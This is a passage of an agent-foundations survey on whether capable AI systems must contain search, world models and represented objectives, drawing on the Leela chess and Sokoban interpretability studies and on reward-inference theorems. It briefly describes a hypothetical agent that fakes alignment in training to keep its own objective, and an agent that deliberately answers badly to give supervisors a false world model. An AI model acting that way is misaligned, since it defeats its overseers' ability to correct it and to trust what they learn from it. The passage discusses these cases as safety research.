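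A theorem about search therefore has to show when the system works out its plan as well as what information it contains.

### The compression argument

The usual reason to expect trained systems to compute plans instead of storing them is that a search algorithm can be shorter than a list of the right actions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that must output a path through a single long maze. If the path has 100,000 junctions with two choices at each, it takes 100,000 bits to write down. A general maze-solver might take 10,000 bits and would work on other mazes too. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce the maze-solver, even with only one maze to train on.

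They also have a simple model of how variety favours search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit means halving the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend some of this on making the system able to do x bits of optimisation for itself in each situation, which costs f(x). It spreads the rest over the N situations, so the total for each is

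(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With ten kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 5, and 97.5 of the 102.5 bits in each situation come from training. With a hundred kinds, the best choice is to use all of P for search, which gives 31.6 bits in each situation, compared with 10 without search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and accept that many of its assumptions are questionable. The important one for the conjecture is that every situation needs a completely different policy, so training can only tune separate answers or build a searcher. The rule for stacking the "fruitcake" blocks and the simple rules for perfect play at noughts and crosses are neither separate answers nor searchers.

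A proof could still take from the argument the premise that the system is much shorter than a list of its answers. It would then have to show that a short system that does well must search, or at least usually does, and this has not been proved. The argument shows only the converse, that a short system that searches does well on some tasks.

There is also no proof that real training favours short programs strongly enough. Hubinger and colleagues say this is less clear for realistic training methods than for a hypothetical process that looks for the shortest source code. Most training improves a network in small steps, so it might never reach a search algorithm if a partly built one is useless.

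How size is measured also matters. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never contains a search. A program can repeat the same ten lines a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition, so a circuit's size also reflects the amount of computation. A network with a fixed number of layers is like a circuit in this respect, whereas a recurrent network can repeat a procedure without growing because it applies the same layers at every time step.

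### Chess without explicit search

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network could plausibly play chess well only by learning something like an internal tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed that a network can play very well without any search program attached. They used Stockfish 16, an engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion examples.

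The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the positions were in the training data. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version used to train it.

The games did include some search, however. Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced win the same score, so in winning positions the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. To prevent this, they let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both the network and Stockfish gave all five a winning chance above 99%.

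They also trained three versions of a smaller network with 9 million parameters, and the definitions of search treat these differently.

| What the network predicts | How the system chooses a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's move | Plays the most probable move | 65.7% |
| The chance of winning after each move | Scores every legal move and plays the best | 83.3% |
| The chance of winning from a position | Makes each legal move on a copy of the board and scores the resulting position | 77.5% |

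The last system has a planning module in Altair's sense, though it looks only one move ahead. It uses the rules of chess as a world model, considers every legal move and predicts the resulting position. The second compares moves without predicting positions, which satisfies Hubinger and colleagues' definition if the winning chance counts as an explicit objective. The first satisfies none of the definitions unless the network itself is searching. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the differences in performance mostly to the amount of training data, so the scores are weak evidence about the value of search.

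Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, since a deeper network can do more steps of search. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen, and slightly lower with thirty-two. These results are compatible with internal search, but depth could also help a network combine rules of thumb.

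### Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inner workings of a network of similar strength. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a tree search, and the paper studies it without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier version. It processes the 64 squares of the board separately, so researchers can test what it stores about each one.

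"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles and keeps the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. A typical solution is to sacrifice a piece, let the opponent capture it and then give checkmate. The paper counts each player's moves separately, so the checkmate is the third move.

Researchers tested whether the chess network Leela uses information about the third move to choose the first by replacing its internal state for one square with the state from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the same replacement on the most influential other square would cut it only to about 37%.

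They then found routes by which this information travels. One connection in layer 12, out of about 1.5 million such connections, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Switching it off would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts of the network connect squares in the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers blocked those parts from passing on the consequences of the third move, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random weights.

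This is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on a representation of future moves. But Jenner and colleagues selected positions likely to need look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each. They reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as you would expect if Leela compares them. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. He can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, in which Leela might recognise a familiar type of sacrifice and recall the whole sequence, much as the table robot looks up its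 next room. The future moves would then affect Leela's choice even though it had not worked them out.

A network can also look ahead without using the result in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played had it stopped at each layer. Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The signs of look-ahead were still present in the failures. In 97.0% of them, the part of Leela that estimates who will win rated the position after the correct move higher.

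Leela played a quiet move in 68.3% of these cases, although the solution was usually a capture or a check. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When they adjusted the network's internal states to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Leela therefore contains at least part of a planning process that doesn't always determine its moves. A measure of agent structure that only checked whether the process exists would miss this.

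### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model or planner. They trained probes to find where the network represented its future moves and the directions in which it would push the boxes. When they changed these representations, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. They compared the way its plans developed to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

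They also found that these plans emerged in training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. That ability helps to distinguish computed plans from stored ones, because a system that is still improving its plan may gain a lot by waiting, while the table robot in the building gains nothing. It isn't proof, since a large enough table could include different answers for longer waits. Sandmann and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence that networks can learn to plan.

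These studies show that training can produce some kind of planning that nobody programmed in. They don't show that strong play requires planning, because nobody has shown that an equally strong network without it is impossible or unlikely.

### What a theorem about search would need

Suppose that each morning we tell the robots in the building which doors are locked, and then give them a destination they can still reach. The 40 doors can be locked in about 1.1 trillion combinations. A table with a route for each of them would take up about 600 terabytes, while a map and a route-finder would fit in a few kilobytes. Three conditions together exclude the table:

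- The system faces new problems after training. If the doors never changed, half a kilobyte of stored answers would be enough.
- It can't store much. With 600 terabytes, the robot could have an answer ready for every morning.
- It has time to compute. A simple route-finder needs to check each door at most twice, or 80 checks in all. If the robot had time for only ten, it couldn't even read the list of locked doors, and no policy would do well.

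As Jonsson and Bäckström's result showed, the tasks must also be ones that some small, fast policy can do.

These conditions rule out a complete list of answers, but they don't establish how the remaining systems work. For example, the robot could give its destination the number 0, then repeatedly number every other room one higher than the lowest-numbered room it can enter from there. Once the numbers stop changing, it always moves to the lowest-numbered room it can enter. This finds a shortest route without proposing or comparing complete routes. The method clearly fits Wentworth's definition, but it is debatable whether it has candidate actions in Altair's sense before its last step. It would therefore be better for a theorem to conclude only that the system works out its plan after the problem arrives, using a representation of how its actions change the world, and to leave the algorithm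 unspecified.

Even that would require proving that no short, fast program succeeds another way. Such proofs are notoriously hard, which is why Jonsson and Bäckström had to rely on an unproved assumption. But a theorem would cover a specific class of environments, and facts about those environments could make the proof easier.

The premise also has to include problems where rules of thumb give the wrong answer. If these problems are rare, they need a separate bound, because failures on them would barely change an average. In chess, such a bound would exclude a system that never looked ahead. It would also exclude a network like Leela if its late layers overrode the right move too often.

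## Represented objectives

Someone else gave the delivery robots their destinations, so neither robot needed a goal of its own. The conjecture also claims that a capable system probably represents an objective separately from its beliefs about the world.

### Three definitions

Hubinger and colleagues define the objective as the explicit function that an optimiser uses to score its options, and call it a mesa-objective if training produced the optimiser. They distinguish the mesa-objective, which is part of the system's structure, from the behavioural objective, which is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover the behavioural objective from that behaviour. Arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which scores 1 for doing exactly what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else.

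Altair's notion is narrower, because the agent's values have to rank predicted outcomes. This excludes a chess network that scores moves without predicting positions.

Wentworth suggests that the objective refers to parts of the world model. A goal such as "lamp on" could then point to a variable that the model already contains, without including its own description of a lamp. In a model with 1,000 variables, the pointer takes only ten bits. But we have to interpret the model before we can tell what the pointer refers to.

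Hubinger and colleagues give an example of two systems that behave the same way in training but differ in all three kinds of objective. In the training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. One system maximises button presses and the other maximises lamplight, so both press the button as often as they can. But they score plans by different functions, would rank a press with a broken bulb differently, and have objectives that refer to different variables in their models.

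Dovetail's page *Defining agents* suggests that detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents its values. It mentions "retargeting the search", or giving an existing search process a different goal, as one use for this.

### Goals that come from outside

The search program in the rook ending stores its objective, but the recent theorems about world models and memory mostly study systems that receive their goals from outside, as the delivery robots do. In the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues, the questioner chooses the goal and knows what it means. Cifuentes drops other assumptions but keeps this one, even for goals with only two sequences.

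In Nayebi's theorems, the agent's memory depends only on its history and the goal is a separate input, so no conclusion about the memory can show that the agent represents a goal. Yamin and colleagues also let the agent see its goal, while Richens and Everitt assume that we know the utility function. These theorems presuppose the goal, so they can't prove that a system has one of its own.

We can show slightly more if the goal is part of the system's history. Suppose someone tells a robot its destination once, in the morning, and never repeats it. Later, the robot reaches a junction where two equally likely destinations require different doors. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will choose the wrong door half the time, so a robot that does better must have retained something about its destination. But this argument compares two histories with different goals. If a system has had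 the same goal since training, there are no such histories to compare, so the argument doesn't show where that goal is or whether the system stores it at all.

A system can also represent an objective that it doesn't pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a grid whose training rewards it for reaching corner A, although its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, the first two in training. If it goes to B in either of those, training will change its objective to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both, it can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows this will go to A during training, and its behaviour will then fit an objective it doesn't have. It represents A in its beliefs about what training rewards and uses B to choose plans, so finding A encoded in it doesn't show that it pursues A.

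### Goals, beliefs and behaviour

Any two of the environment, the goal and the policy help to determine the third. But to infer a goal from a policy, we usually have to assume that the agent knows its environment as well as we do. Without that assumption, the same behaviour could come from a strange goal or a mistaken belief. For example, a robot that never brings what we ask for may have a bad map or may be pursuing something else. *World Models in Pieces* describes an alternative world that we can construct for any agent that falls well short of the best possible performance on every goal in a set.

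Some theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, assign an agent a utility function and a set of beliefs together. They assume that the agent's preferences satisfy strict consistency axioms, which Richens and colleagues say most current systems violate. The assigned utility function and beliefs are also only a description that fits the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that we may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to a policy that picks its actions at random.

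### One policy, many planners and rewards

We may not be able to infer what an agent wants even if we know the environment and the agent's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who wants to learn a person's reward function but doesn't know how rational the person is. In their terms, a planner is any function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

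Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and returns π, so the pair is compatible with π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The corridor robot from the first section gives a small example. Its moves now always succeed, docking in cell 5 after t steps is worth 0.9^t, and the robot moves right from every other cell. From cell 3 it can dock in two steps by moving right, or in four if it moves left first. Five pairs explain its choice:

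| Reward | The planner chooses | Value of right | Value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for docking | The highest total | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| −1 for docking | The lowest total | −0.81 | −0.66 |
| 1 for each move right | The highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| −1 for each move right | The lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| 0 for everything | Right, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

The second row reverses both the planner and the reward of the first. The reward now penalizes docking, but the planner always chooses the worst action for that reward, so the robot still hurries to the dock. The two pairs agree in every cell, and would agree in any other building. But someone who wanted to help the robot would do opposite things depending on which reward they accepted. A competent assistant that accepted the second reward would keep the robot away from the dock for good.

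The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, or shortest program length. Given any compatible pair, a short extra program can apply the planner to the reward and obtain π. Another short program can turn π into the last pair in the table, or into the third or fourth. So, for some small constant c,

K(last pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c.

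These degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The constant c depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true pair the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable language keeps c small. Counting running time as well doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, because a planner that returns π is as fast as π.

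They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because a realistic account of a person has to contain many precise facts about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity does not favour either the true reward or its opposite.

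The result has limited bearing on the agent-like structure conjecture, because it concerns the labels an observer puts on a policy. The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity don't determine how to divide a policy into planner and reward. It doesn't rule out such a division inside the shortest program for π, which is about as long as the last pair in the table and might itself consist of a sensible planner applied to a sensible reward.

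Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where looking inside an agent would help identify its reward. Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand, and she calls. She may want money and believe, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but combined with different beliefs about Bob's hand, they lead to the same call.

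If we had Alice's algorithm, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. This works only if we know that the variable we are reading represents her chance of winning. Variable names in a program may suggest this, but a brain or a trained network has no such names.

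### Watching the agent in several environments

If we assume that the agent is fully rational and knows its environment, we rule out the reversed planner, but the reward may still be ambiguous. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes. Representational ambiguity remains whatever the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes the best policy, and any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent to everything. Experimental ambiguity arises because two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and observing the agent in more environments can remove it. If we disconnect the button from the lamp, for example, only the system that maximises button presses keeps pressing it.

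Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how every action works needs few environments to learn what an agent values. Suppose a robot values 16 rooms differently. We pair up the rooms and let the robot either stay in its room for good or keep moving between the two. Its choice shows which one it prefers. Four rounds of this find its favourite room, and another four find its least favourite. For each remaining room, we then let the robot choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the favourite room with probability q and to the least favourite otherwise. If the favourite is worth 1, the least favourite 0 and the kitchen 0.7, the robot leaves the kitchen when q rises above 0.7.

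Halving the possible range six times is enough to find each value to within 0.01, and one environment can test every room at once, so we need at most 14 environments. In general, the number grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error we accept. The method resembles the drawer bets, except that it uses known probabilities to find an unknown value instead of using a known goal to find an unknown probability.

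Real observers have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated a ten-by-ten grid in which the observer could only build walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With a single maze, even the best estimate they tried was off by more than 5 for some square. They therefore propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

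Later work uses the same idea. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Singh and Nan Jiang, uses several tasks to infer rewards that carry over to new ones. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers behaviour from more than one expert.

The guarantee depends on the reward being a function of the state alone. If it can also depend on the transition from s to s′, there is another ambiguity that no change of environment removes. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that we can give each state any number Φ(s) and add

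γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition, where γ is the discount per step. Over an endless run, these payments add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Two programs could therefore store quite different rewards and behave identically in every environment.

The agent must also behave optimally in each environment and know how that environment works. Extra environments do not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward produces the same behaviour in all of them.

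### What a theorem about objectives would have to assume

A theorem needs some restriction on how the system turns objectives into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't establish them. A proof that the system contains a search process would provide a structural restriction instead. The objective would be whatever the search uses to choose between plans, including whether it prefers higher or lower values. A route-finder that minimises distance and one that maximises negative distance would therefore have the same objective, although they store opposite numbers.

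The theorem also needs a premise that explains why the objective would be separate from the rest of the system. Good performance at one permanent goal isn't enough, because the goal can be built into the code that pursues it. One possible premise is that the system's goals change after training. Another is that a small edit can redirect the system to a new goal, and that the edit is much shorter than a new program for that goal. The search program in the rook ending meets this second condition, but the table program doesn't. Assuming it would make the theorem less impressive, because a system that is easy to redirect is already close to having a represented objective.

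The environments must also distinguish the objective from its rivals. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the number of objectives shorter than a given one grows exponentially with its length in bits. An objective of 30 bits has about a billion shorter alternatives. One environment can eliminate many rivals at once, as in the test with the rooms, but the environments in ordinary training aren't chosen for this purpose. A limit on the system's length could even favour a rival. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but a desire for food takes much less information to specify than a desire to spread DNA, which would require an innate model of DNA. So a theorem could show at most that the system represents some objective that agrees with the performance measure across the environment class, which need not be the measure itself.

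The theorem also needs a way to connect the system's internal states to things in the world. In Wentworth's definition, the objective is a pointer into the world model, so this connection depends on the model. If we can interpret the model however we like, we can make the pointer refer to almost anything. The same freedom of interpretation let untrained networks pass tests for an algorithm they didn't run.

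## What a proof would do for alignment

If a system's objective is a pointer into its world model, someone who found the pointer could change what it points to. This is the most direct proposed use of agent-like structure, and researchers have suggested several others. Each use requires at least one step that a proof of the conjecture wouldn't provide.

### Changing the goal

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes "retargeting the search". He assumes that a trained system develops a general-purpose search process and an internal concept that would make a good target, such as what its user intends. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find both and then point the search at the concept. Because they would set the objective directly, this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system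 trained on one objective ends up pursuing another.

A proof of the conjecture would support the assumption about search, provided the search process in the theorem could be given other goals, but it would not support the assumption about concepts. Wentworth thinks engineers would probably have to write the target in the system's own concepts and repeat the edit throughout training. They would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the relevant concepts might exist but be very fuzzy.

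Some commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that the search would be the important part. One expected a system to compare ten plans, or perhaps a million, so most of its skill would lie in coming up with good ones. Another cited Stockfish, whose search relies on specialised rules of thumb and endgame tables that help only with winning and would be useless if the goal were to collect as many pawns as possible. The search program in the rook ending avoids this problem because it follows every line to the end and needs no rules of thumb.

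Wentworth replied that a general searcher can generate its own rules of thumb by ignoring constraints. If we ignore a maze's walls, the shortest route to any destination is a straight line, and its length helps to guide a search through the real maze. He also pointed out that people can pursue almost any task we give them, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The first commenter accepted that a trained system could work like this, but still expected search to play a smaller role. In Leela, for example, redirecting the look-ahead might not change the late layers' preference for safe positions.

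### Counting dangerous systems

Dovetail hopes to make arguments about the dangers of AI more precise. According to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, everyone who thinks powerful AI poses an existential risk currently relies on conceptual arguments, many parts of which could become theorems. The group thinks this would make it easier to coordinate and to justify regulation.

Some of these arguments involve counting. If far more of the systems that do well in training are dangerous than safe, training will probably produce a dangerous one. Dovetail thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk is about this ratio and how different training methods affect it. It is betting that a system's safety depends largely on general properties such as how close it is to an ideal agent, that mathematics is an efficient way to study these properties, and that the results will apply to systems people build.

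Developers usually train a system until its errors fall to some level, and Dovetail thinks this condition could probably be translated into a premise about behaviour. A proof of the conjecture might then show that nearly all systems that reach this level have agent-like structure, but not what their objectives are.

Suppose a robot's objective is a ranking of 16 rooms, and training determines only the order of four of them. About 870 billion full rankings are compatible with its training, and perhaps only one is the one its builders wanted. To calculate the probability of getting that ranking, we would also need to know how likely training is to produce each one. Training that favours simple rankings might produce the intended one nearly every time, or never.

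Dovetail also thinks that a proof would be a fairly strong argument for whichever definition of an agent it used. The strength of that argument depends on how natural the premise is, since a contrived premise could support a contrived definition. Altair similarly asks whether the conditions of such a theorem describe something that occurs naturally. Harwood and colleagues objected that the drawer bets don't describe anything that occurs naturally.

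### Extracting the world model

Richens and colleagues think their recovery theorem could be useful for oversight. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans before it acts. Agents trained without such a model might become capable in environments that nobody can model, so their supervisors would have nothing to check the plans against. The theorem would let supervisors extract a world model from the agent itself.

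The missing step is a practical algorithm, which Richens and colleagues leave to future work. Their algorithm has to query the agent about every combination of state, action and next state. A world described by 40 on-off facts has about a trillion states, which gives more than 10^24 combinations for each action. It also assumes that the agent is trying to win its bets, so an agent that deliberately bet badly would give its supervisors a false model.

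This benefit doesn't depend on the agent-like structure conjecture, since the algorithm works equally well on a lookup table.

### Does structure matter?

A proof that a structure exists might not help anyone find it. In Altair's formalism, the conclusion is a single number, which wouldn't identify the parts of a network that hold the model or the search. Looking for them with very flexible tools is risky, because such tools "found" an algorithm in untrained Pythia models. A proof would be more useful if it showed how to construct what it claims exists, as the recovery theorem does. A proof could also specify what passes between the model and the search, which would give researchers something narrower to look for.

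A theorem about a limit might not apply to any actual system. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a policy's agent structure is at least 1 − ε, where ε = 50/log₂ t after t steps. Then ε tends to zero, but the theorem gives no information about a system until it has run for more than 10^15 steps. It could still show which quantities matter, such as a system's size relative to the variety of its environments. Explicit bounds are also possible, since the recovery theorem gives a definite error for each goal depth.

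Systems without agent-like structure, such as viruses, can also do harm. Dovetail claims only that agents are much more dangerous, and there is good reason to think so, since an agent can look for another route when someone blocks the first. But two systems that behave identically in a class of environments do the same harm there, whatever their structure. Knowing that a system lacks agent-like structure can therefore reassure us only about situations outside that class. This is still important, because nobody can test a powerful system in every situation it will face.

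A more basic objection comes from Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing them to it. On this view, both chess programs want checkmate, and it is a mistake to ask which of them is really an agent. We can accept this and still care that only one of them is easy to redirect, whichever we call an agent. Attributing beliefs and goals to a system also has limits as a way to predict its behaviour, even if the system is perfectly rational.

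### Predicting an agent in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out these limits. They assume that an AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always chooses what the model predicts will be best. They also assume that we know what it is trying to achieve, and that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where we observe it. The model only has to match the AI's behaviour, so it needn't be a separate part of the system.

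In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels, A or B. We then give every patient a second drug that sets their blood pressure to A. In the original data, 40% of patients were at level A. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half. The other 60% might respond differently at level A, because hidden factors can influence both a person's blood pressure and their response to treatment.

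| | Success among patients already at A | Possible success once everyone is at A | One model that fits the data | Another model that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 100% | 40% to 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment 0 | 50% | 20% to 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI will choose treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. Both models fit everything we have seen, so we can't rule out either choice.

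We can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. With the same success rates at level A, this would require more than two-thirds of the original patients to be at that level. Watching the AI in several environments also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if we tell the AI only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any choice. Information about the new patients may help, although in their example it isn't enough.

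We also can't tell from an AI's behaviour whether it believes it is being fair, if fairness means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the range of possible beliefs about the difference between a patient's outcomes in the two groups always has a width of 1 and includes zero. We can learn more about whether it believes it is causing harm. In the original environment, it must believe that between 0% and 40% of patients would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

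These results also depend on knowing the AI's goal. If it pursues an outcome other than the one we measure, and we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't predict its choices in the new environment at all.

A proof that the AI has *some* world model wouldn't help us here, because the prediction depends on which one it has. An agent that met Richens and Everitt's condition of adapting well to every such change would need the correct model, so we could predict its choice by finding out how the treatments really work. For any other agent, we would have to read its model. This is a good argument for looking inside AI systems, but it reduces the value of a theorem that proves only that they contain a world model.

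### Where the system ends

To look inside a system, we have to know where it begins and ends. Many current AI agents consist of a language model that runs inside ordinary software. The software sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model outputs a proposed action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the record. This repeats until a stopping rule applies. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between the model and the software the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The software controls the agent's memory, its permissions and when it stops or tries again. The model receives information about these only through text.

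Several widely used frameworks work this way. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes Letta, whose main functions include managing memory, and LangGraph, which saves an agent's progress so that the agent can pause and resume.

If we treat the model and its software as one system, the conjecture is nearly true by design. *Agentic Software* (2026) defines an AI agent system as a language model, a set of tools, a memory and a planning mechanism. The objective might be a sentence in a file, which we could read without a theorem. But the planning mechanism might just prompt the language model to write a plan, in which case we still don't know whether anything inside the network searches.

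If the system is the language model alone, the software's record becomes part of its environment, like the chalk marks in the maze. In the dark corridor, a model that receives the text "last reading: open; moved right; current reading: wall" can act correctly without any memory of its own. The memory theorems would then imply nothing about what the network stores. The conjecture's premise is also harder to apply, because the model only produces text and depends on the software to turn it into actions.

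Where we draw the boundary also affects what we can infer from good performance. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that small changes to instruction or memory format can change an agent's behaviour considerably, and that badly designed software can hide what a model can do. A bound on agent structure inferred from one combination of model and software might therefore not hold for the same model in better software. A limit on description length would have to specify whether it covers the network, the record and any search engine the agent consults.

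Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, treat the physical world, the agent's memory and the outputs of its tools as one connected system, so they don't have to choose a boundary. They describe five levels of agency, from a fixed rule to a system that redesigns its own controller and objectives as it runs. At the highest level, there may be no lasting objective that one could identify with a theorem.

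A clear boundary between the model and the software around it makes oversight easier. Engineers can record every action, restrict the agent's permissions and change its goal by editing text, without finding a search process in the network. However, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that the boundary will weaken as developers train models on the results of long sequences of actions. The model then learns its own habits for choosing tools, updating its memory and stopping, even if the software stays the same. Restrictions in the software would still limit what the agent can do, but they wouldn't ensure that the model had the right goals. A theorem about what training puts inside networks would be more useful for these agents than for those whose agent-like parts are mostly in the software.

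### What a disproof would be worth

Dovetail thinks a disproof could also be useful. If it helped us understand particular kinds of safe and useful systems, society might be confident enough to build them. This would also reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making AI safe, and weaken the economic incentive to build dangerous systems.

How much a disproof would help alignment depends on what it shows. An enormous lookup table could refute a version of the conjecture that didn't limit size, but nobody could build such a table. A useful disproof would describe capable systems that people can build and explain why they are safe in untested situations. Wentworth asks that a disproof rule out anything basically like the claim, which would at least exclude trivial counterexamples.

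A disproof could also be bad news. Wentworth's fallback argument is that trained systems may not be very dangerous if they lack a general-purpose search process. This is reassuring only if dangerous capabilities require such a process. If the conjecture is false because systems can reliably steer the world without searching, there would be no search process to retarget, and the systems might still be dangerous.

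### How to judge the work

Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) says his field is neither quite science nor quite mathematics, because it uses mathematics to understand a real phenomenon without yet knowing which mathematical objects describe it. He finds it hard to think of a relevant experiment, because powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test, and he thinks existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he studies. He compares this to Turing working out the theory of computation without needing experiments. Dovetail similarly says its problems have no well-defined criteria for success. The aim is to find definitions people come to agree on and methods that work.

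A commenter on Altair's post argued that a theory of agents can be tested on people and existing AI models, and that if it tells us nothing about either, we have little reason to trust it about future AI. The commenter added that most mathematics never has a practical use, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. Another commenter replied that many important scientific ideas, including some of Einstein's and Galileo's, began as pure thought, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The first commenter answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them.

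Checking a proof doesn't require an experiment, as Altair says. But he also asks whether a theorem's conditions occur naturally, which depends partly on what training produces, and we can study that in existing networks. For example, Kwa and Altair have different expectations about how a system's size affects its structure. Researchers could test these by training networks of several sizes on increasingly varied mazes, then using the methods from the work on Leela and Sokoban to see which networks plan.
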